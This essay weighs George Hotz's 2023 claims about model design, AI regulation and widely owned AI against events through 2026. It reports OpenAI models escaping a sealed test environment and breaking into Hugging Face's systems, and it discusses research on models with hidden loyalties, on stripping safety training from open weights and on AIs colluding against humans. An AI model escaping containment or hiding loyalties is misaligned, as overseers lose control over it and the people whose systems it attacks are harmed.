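Developers have found many ways to improve mixtures of experts since GPT-4. If the leak is right, GPT-4's routers chose from 120 possible pairs of experts in each layer. Kimi K3's router picks 16 experts out of 896, which gives more than 10³³ combinations, and two further experts process every token. With so many experts, a router can easily send too many tokens to a few. The rest then learn very little, and other GPUs sit idle until those holding the overused experts finish. Kimi (2026) describes a new method for spreading the tokens evenly. According to the paper, this generation's changes in design, training and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

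Mixtures of experts also suit Hotz's own product, the tinybox. gpt-oss-120b has nearly twice as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, but running it means reading only about 5 gigabytes of weights for each token, compared with LLaMA's 130. This is because only a few of its parameters are active for each token and OpenAI stores the experts in about half a byte per parameter. The model would fit on the 2023 tinybox with more than half the memory to spare. The largest mixtures need much more hardware, and Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips.

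### Was the secret dull?

Hotz inferred from his rule about secretive companies that GPT-4's design had to be unimpressive, and he added that anyone could get the same result by spending eight times the money. Patel and Wong partly agreed. They thought OpenAI kept the design closed because "what they've built is replicable", and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match it soon, as several did. OpenAI had itself listed competition first among its reasons for secrecy, and a company has the most reason to hide a design when rivals could copy it.

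But a design can be easy to copy and still be very good, and Patel and Wong also called OpenAI's engineering "amazing". Eight times the money would not have been enough either. Multiplying active parameters by training tokens gives a rough measure of the computation used to train a model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so on the leaked figures GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation. Most of the increase came from training on 43 times as much text, since the active parameters grew only 1.6-fold.

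OpenAI also had to know that such an expensive run would work. In its technical report, OpenAI describes predicting GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The idea was useful in its own right, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

### Did smaller models trained for longer win?

Hotz expected people to "train smaller models for longer", and he was right about the longer training. If the leaks are accurate, GPT-4 was trained on about 47 tokens for each active parameter. The figure was 484 for Kimi K2, 673 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and nearly 2,500 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Later developers went much further and kept getting better models, which contradicts his claim that OpenAI had "maxed out" longer training.

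V4-Flash is the best evidence for his forecast. Before the final stages of training, it beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones. DeepSeek reports that the finished model, when allowed to reason at length, performs about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By the same rough measure, V4-Flash's main training run used about a ninth as much computing power as GPT-4's. That excludes later training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and had the final model learn from them. Solar Open 2 also supports the forecast. On a test of Korean office work, it essentially matched V4-Pro, which is more than six times its size.

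Still, when the same developer trains both, the bigger model is usually better. V4-Flash trails V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Moonshot made K3 nearly three times the size of K2, more than tripled the active parameters, and didn't price it as a cheap alternative to the best closed models. Hotz was right that small models would become good enough for many uses, but the best models are still very large ones that developers have given the same long training.

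## Why did Hotz trust widely owned AI more than regulation, and does the argument hold?

Hotz feared the people who would control a restricted AI more than he feared the AI itself. Later events and research mostly support that fear. His remedy of giving everyone an AI is weaker because it works only if AIs do what their owners want and defenders can keep up with attackers.

He never set out the whole argument on Latent Space. He made scattered remarks there, and the missing parts are in his funding post of May 2023 and in a much longer interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, released on 30 June 2023. Together they give four steps:

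1. A few organisations may come to control most of the world's computing power. This comes from the funding post, in which geohot wrote that he never wanted to live in a world with a market for "maybe five computers". He told Fridman that if Nvidia's chips became ten times better than everyone else's, whoever could secure Nvidia would have a big advantage. In both interviews he feared that the government would nationalise the company.
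2. Those organisations don't want what you want. On Latent Space he called the alignment problem, which is usually taken to mean getting an AI to do what people intend, "so misstated". What mattered to him was whether the company or government that owned the computer shared your interests. He thought that it didn't, and "that's how you end up dead".
3. Rules that restrict AI for safety's sake would tighten their hold. Latent Space has only his alarm at Altman's testimony, and the reasoning is in the Fridman interview. Hotz said he could respect the view that nobody should have powerful AI, but not the view that only "trusted authorities" should, because bad people are the ones who get power.
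4. So everyone should own AI. The funding post has the goal, and the Fridman interview has the reason, which is that "good outnumbers bad". If you give AI to a few people, you may have picked bad ones. If you give it to everybody, most of it goes to good people.

Oddly, Hotz told Fridman that companies could keep their models' weights as their product, though he said it would be "polite" to publish designs and breakthroughs. If every developer kept its weights, people could own plenty of computing power and have no strong model to run on it.

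### "Cancer doesn't win"

When swyx asked what "The Goddess of Everything Else" meant to him, Hotz replied that AI "is not really going to kill us". Seconds later he said there was "a decent chance that AI kills 95% of us", which would leave 400 million of eight billion people alive.

He had given Fridman a fuller version. He said AI would destroy "everything we call society today" but not the species, because some people would manage without technology and rebuild, with strong taboos against it. He thought countries had held back from nuclear war because a conqueror has little use for irradiated rubble, but that people would use AI because it is easier to use for limited aims. He also thought we might amuse ourselves to death with endless generated video, and that the machines would then die out too, since they can't reproduce without a chip factory.

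Scott Alexander's fable explains why Hotz expected something to survive. In it, the Goddess of Cancer makes living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. A rival goddess lets them keep multiplying but shows them that they can do it better by cooperating, so cells join into bodies and people into societies. The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because that is its only goal. Hotz called it "a perfect form of cancer" and said that cancer doesn't win.

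But cancer kills about ten million people a year. Humanity survives it because a tumour nearly always dies with its host and there are billions of other hosts, whereas we have only one Earth for an AI to consume. The comparison also fits regulation better than Hotz's remedy, because the body limits cancer by controlling its own cells. Some genes stop damaged cells from dividing, and immune cells kill many of those that divide anyway.

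Hotz also criticised effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible and whose best-known supporter is the investor Marc Andreessen. Hotz liked Andreessen but didn't think the movement was serious. He said its members had discovered that the news was lying to them and had responded by complaining on Twitter. He didn't say they were wrong to want faster progress.

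### What Altman asked for

At a Senate judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and mandatory audits by outside experts. He said that new laws shouldn't hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he said small developers would still have to follow some rules, because small models can also do harm.

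This was much narrower than the clampdown Hotz imagined. Altman suggested that the easiest threshold would be the amount of compute used in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 2×10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 on the leaked figures. One 2023 tinybox running at half its peak speed would need almost 1,900 years to do that many, so a threshold near GPT-4's level would not have affected its owner.

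Altman thought a threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, though harder to define. Such a threshold would have mattered more to Hotz's customers because it would have covered the strongest open models, however cheaply their developers had trained them. The agency would then have partly decided what people could run at home.

Hotz didn't trust Altman's motives. He said, evidently with sarcasm, that Altman was "a genuinely good guy" with no interest in power. He told Fridman that OpenAI had used safety to "hype up their company" when it held back GPT-2, a model that looked very weak by 2023. Fridman suggested that OpenAI had been practising careful release on a weak model, and Hotz called that suggestion "a charitable interpretation".

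An email that came out in the Musk lawsuit makes his suspicion look reasonable. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

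So Altman was thinking about how to weaken competitors seven months before he asked for licences. But the method he had in mind was an open model for home computers, which is just what Hotz wanted people to have. A free model from the market leader can deprive smaller developers of money, so openness doesn't always spread power. The passage doesn't mention regulation, so it can't show why Altman later asked for it.

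Hotz had a financial interest in widely owned AI. His company sells computers to people who want to run AI privately, and he wrote in the funding post that if it could take some of Nvidia's profits, "we will be very very rich". His story that Altman's testimony made him start the company also doesn't quite fit the dates. On 24 May, eight days after the hearing, he announced that the investors' money was already in the bank. He told Fridman a different story, that he was thinking about AI chips and began to worry about an Nvidia monopoly.

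### Was he right to fear the few?

The best research on this point supports Hotz. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in a democracy. Someone who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that can do their work removes that check. The danger is greater if the AIs are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built such loyalty into them, or if only a few people can use the strongest models.

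Their remedies differ from his, though. They want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest systems. They also want developers to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and to train models to refuse to help with a coup. Most of this requires rules and inspectors. Owning a model wouldn't be enough to detect a hidden loyalty either, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

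Companies have also used their control against customers. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake*, complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when people used it to improve someone else's model. A model on a customer's own machine can't change like that without the customer's consent. Hotz told Fridman that the basic problem with the cloud is "who owns the off switch".

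The US government used that switch in 2026. In June it barred foreign nationals anywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models, as Lambert and Xu describe, shortly after an executive order on reviewing AI models. The AI newsletter The Innermost Loop reports in *Welcome to July 4, 2026* (2026) that the government had Anthropic's Mythos withdrawn and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test when it was re-released, ten points lower than in June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 in early July, after its testing centre, CAISI, had examined the model. It had already lifted similar ones on Anthropic's models, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 8, 2026* (2026).

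Hotz's warning came true almost exactly for a foreign company that had built its product on one of these models. A company running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines would have lost nothing. But Hotz had expected safety rules to protect the leading firms, and these rules hit Anthropic and OpenAI first. Altman had also asked for roughly an "FDA for AI", an agency that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the White House's departing AI adviser promised there would be no such agency.

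Open models could be regulated next. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 14, 2026* (2026) reports that in July the government was considering a rule that would clear American models, open or closed, if they were no more capable than China's best open-weight model. Under it, an American developer could freely publish a model that matched China's best but might need permission for a better one. Lambert expected open weights to have six months before policy pushed them aside.

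Nvidia remains privately owned. But the US government took a stake of about 10% in its rival Intel in 2025, and Lambert and Xu mention the possibility of state shares in AI developers, so the fear wasn't absurd. The government had also stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China without a licence in October 2022, before Hotz spoke. A year later it extended the rules to the RTX 4090, the gaming card in the tinybox pro.

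Hotz wanted to make such limits "structurally" impossible, but the tiny corp can't do that by selling boxes of AMD cards. TSMC in Taiwan makes the main chips for both AMD and Nvidia, and the same export rules cover both companies. Only chips people already own are fairly safe from a new rule.

### Would everyone's AI obey them?

Hotz treated alignment as a conflict between people. A company may be hostile to you, but its AI may also fail to do what the company wants, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. If AIs don't reliably obey, giving one to everybody spreads the danger without giving people more power.

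Hotz told Fridman that the idea of a machine turning on its creator was "sci-fi B movie garbage", and that if an AI wrote viruses, it would be because a human had told it to.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that is hard to fit into that picture. During an internal test of their cyber security skills, two of its models escaped from the sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed the incident. People had presumably told the models to attack something, so Hotz was partly right, but a sealed test is meant to keep the attack inside. An expert cited in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) denies that the breach proves Altman's claim about the singularity,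 but a program can do unwanted damage long before it is smarter than everyone.

Connor Leahy pressed Hotz on this in a debate in August 2023. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and published language models, but had come to think AI far too dangerous to hand out. He argued that until someone learns to control very capable AI, the future will belong to the machines, whether good or bad people built them. Hotz still preferred the risks of freedom to central control. He said that if he had a superintelligence, he would build a spaceship and leave at close to the speed of light. That plan may make sense for Hotz, but it implies that a world where everyone has a superintelligence might not be a good place to live.

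Hotz defended the argument better in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that month. He doubted that an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence overnight, and he expected many AIs to compete and hold one another back. Yudkowsky answered that the speed hardly mattered if humans ended up surrounded by much smarter machines. He added that such machines might find ways to trust one another and make a deal that excluded humans. Hotz thought they would face the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, and that intelligence wouldn't help them escape it.

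Nobody knows who is right about that. But even if AIs fail to cooperate, Hotz's argument holds only if their conflicts leave people unharmed, and civilians often suffer in wars between evenly matched powers.

### When does "good outnumbers bad" work?

Hotz's argument from numbers works when good people can undo or block what bad people do. His example was propaganda. If an intelligence agency sends a thousand bots to persuade you of something, an AI on your computer could recognise the campaign and filter it out, much as an ad blocker does. If enough people used such filters, a few manipulators would have little effect.

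Hotz's argument fails if one AI can cause a catastrophe that the others can't stop. Suppose a million people each own an AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe, even though almost every owner is harmless. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, because many people would run copies of the same few models, and a fault in one model could appear in all its copies at once.

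Hotz accepted this kind of reasoning for nuclear weapons. When Fridman pointed out that a small trusted group controls them, Hotz replied that AI was different because a nuclear weapon can't defend against another. By that test, everyone should have AI for filtering propaganda, but perhaps not AI that can design a new disease. A better AI can help develop a vaccine, but factories still have to make the vaccine and people have to take it while the disease spreads.

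Hotz said that anyone capable of building a bomb could already find the instructions, and that the hard part was getting the materials. Fridman objected that AI would still make building one easier. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this dispute testable by asking how much harm an open model adds beyond the harm people can already do with search engines and closed models. They call this the marginal risk, and they found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured it.

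OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and added only a little to what existing open models could do in biology.

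That is reassuring about gpt-oss, but comparing each new release with the last can hide a large total change. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the best open one before it, developers can justify every step, and after ten steps the public has a model nobody would have released at the start. The American proposal to clear any model that doesn't exceed China's best open weights has the same flaw.

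### Weights that nobody can recall

Hotz had seen with comma.ai that regulators can't withdraw code once it is public. The same is true of model weights. He regarded this as protection, but it is also the main safety objection to releasing them. A company that finds its hosted model helps people make weapons can change the model that afternoon. Once weights are public, though, anyone can keep the old version, and can often remove its safety training with a modest amount of extra training.

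Lambert and Xu's comparison with open-source software fails here. They point out that over 90% of cloud computing runs on Linux, which is free and open. Users install fixes for flaws in Linux because the fixes protect them, but someone who is misusing a model has no reason to install a safer one.

Developers could avoid teaching a model dangerous things in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and its general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. It could still use dangerous information that someone pasted into the prompt. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because the same knowledge makes a model good at ordinary programming.

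The harm has begun to show in hacking. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, so keeping weights secret wouldn't have stopped all of them. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. For now the threat looks more like Hotz's propaganda example than a new disease, provided that the good majority install their updates.

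### Hotz in 2026

Hotz has become more scornful of warnings about AI. On 21 June 2026 he published "The Doom Justifies the Valuation". He thinks talk of catastrophe and mass unemployment helps AI companies justify enormous valuations, because a technology that will take everyone's job would seem worth almost any price. He wanted someone to write instead about how the bubble might unwind and how to build an economy that lasts.

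This extends his earlier comments about OpenAI and GPT-2, but it fits poorly with his own forecasts. In 2023 he gave AI a decent chance of killing 95% of people and expected machines to replace everything in about twenty years, even though he wasn't selling shares in OpenAI. One reader objected that the restrictions on Mythos were plainly bad for Anthropic's profits, so the company had little reason to exaggerate. Another wrote that every employee of Anthropic or OpenAI they knew sincerely believed in the danger. Sincere warnings can still raise a company's value, so Hotz may be right about their effect but wrong about why people make them.

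On 12 July he made a more careful case against the valuations. He accepted that AI would create a great deal of value but doubted that the leading developers would keep much of it, because competition from cheaper models would erode their profits. If he is right, his 2023 argument is weaker, because companies that can't stop rivals from copying their product are less likely to end up ruling everybody else. But they might still own most of the computers, in which case a government that wanted control would have only a few companies to deal with.
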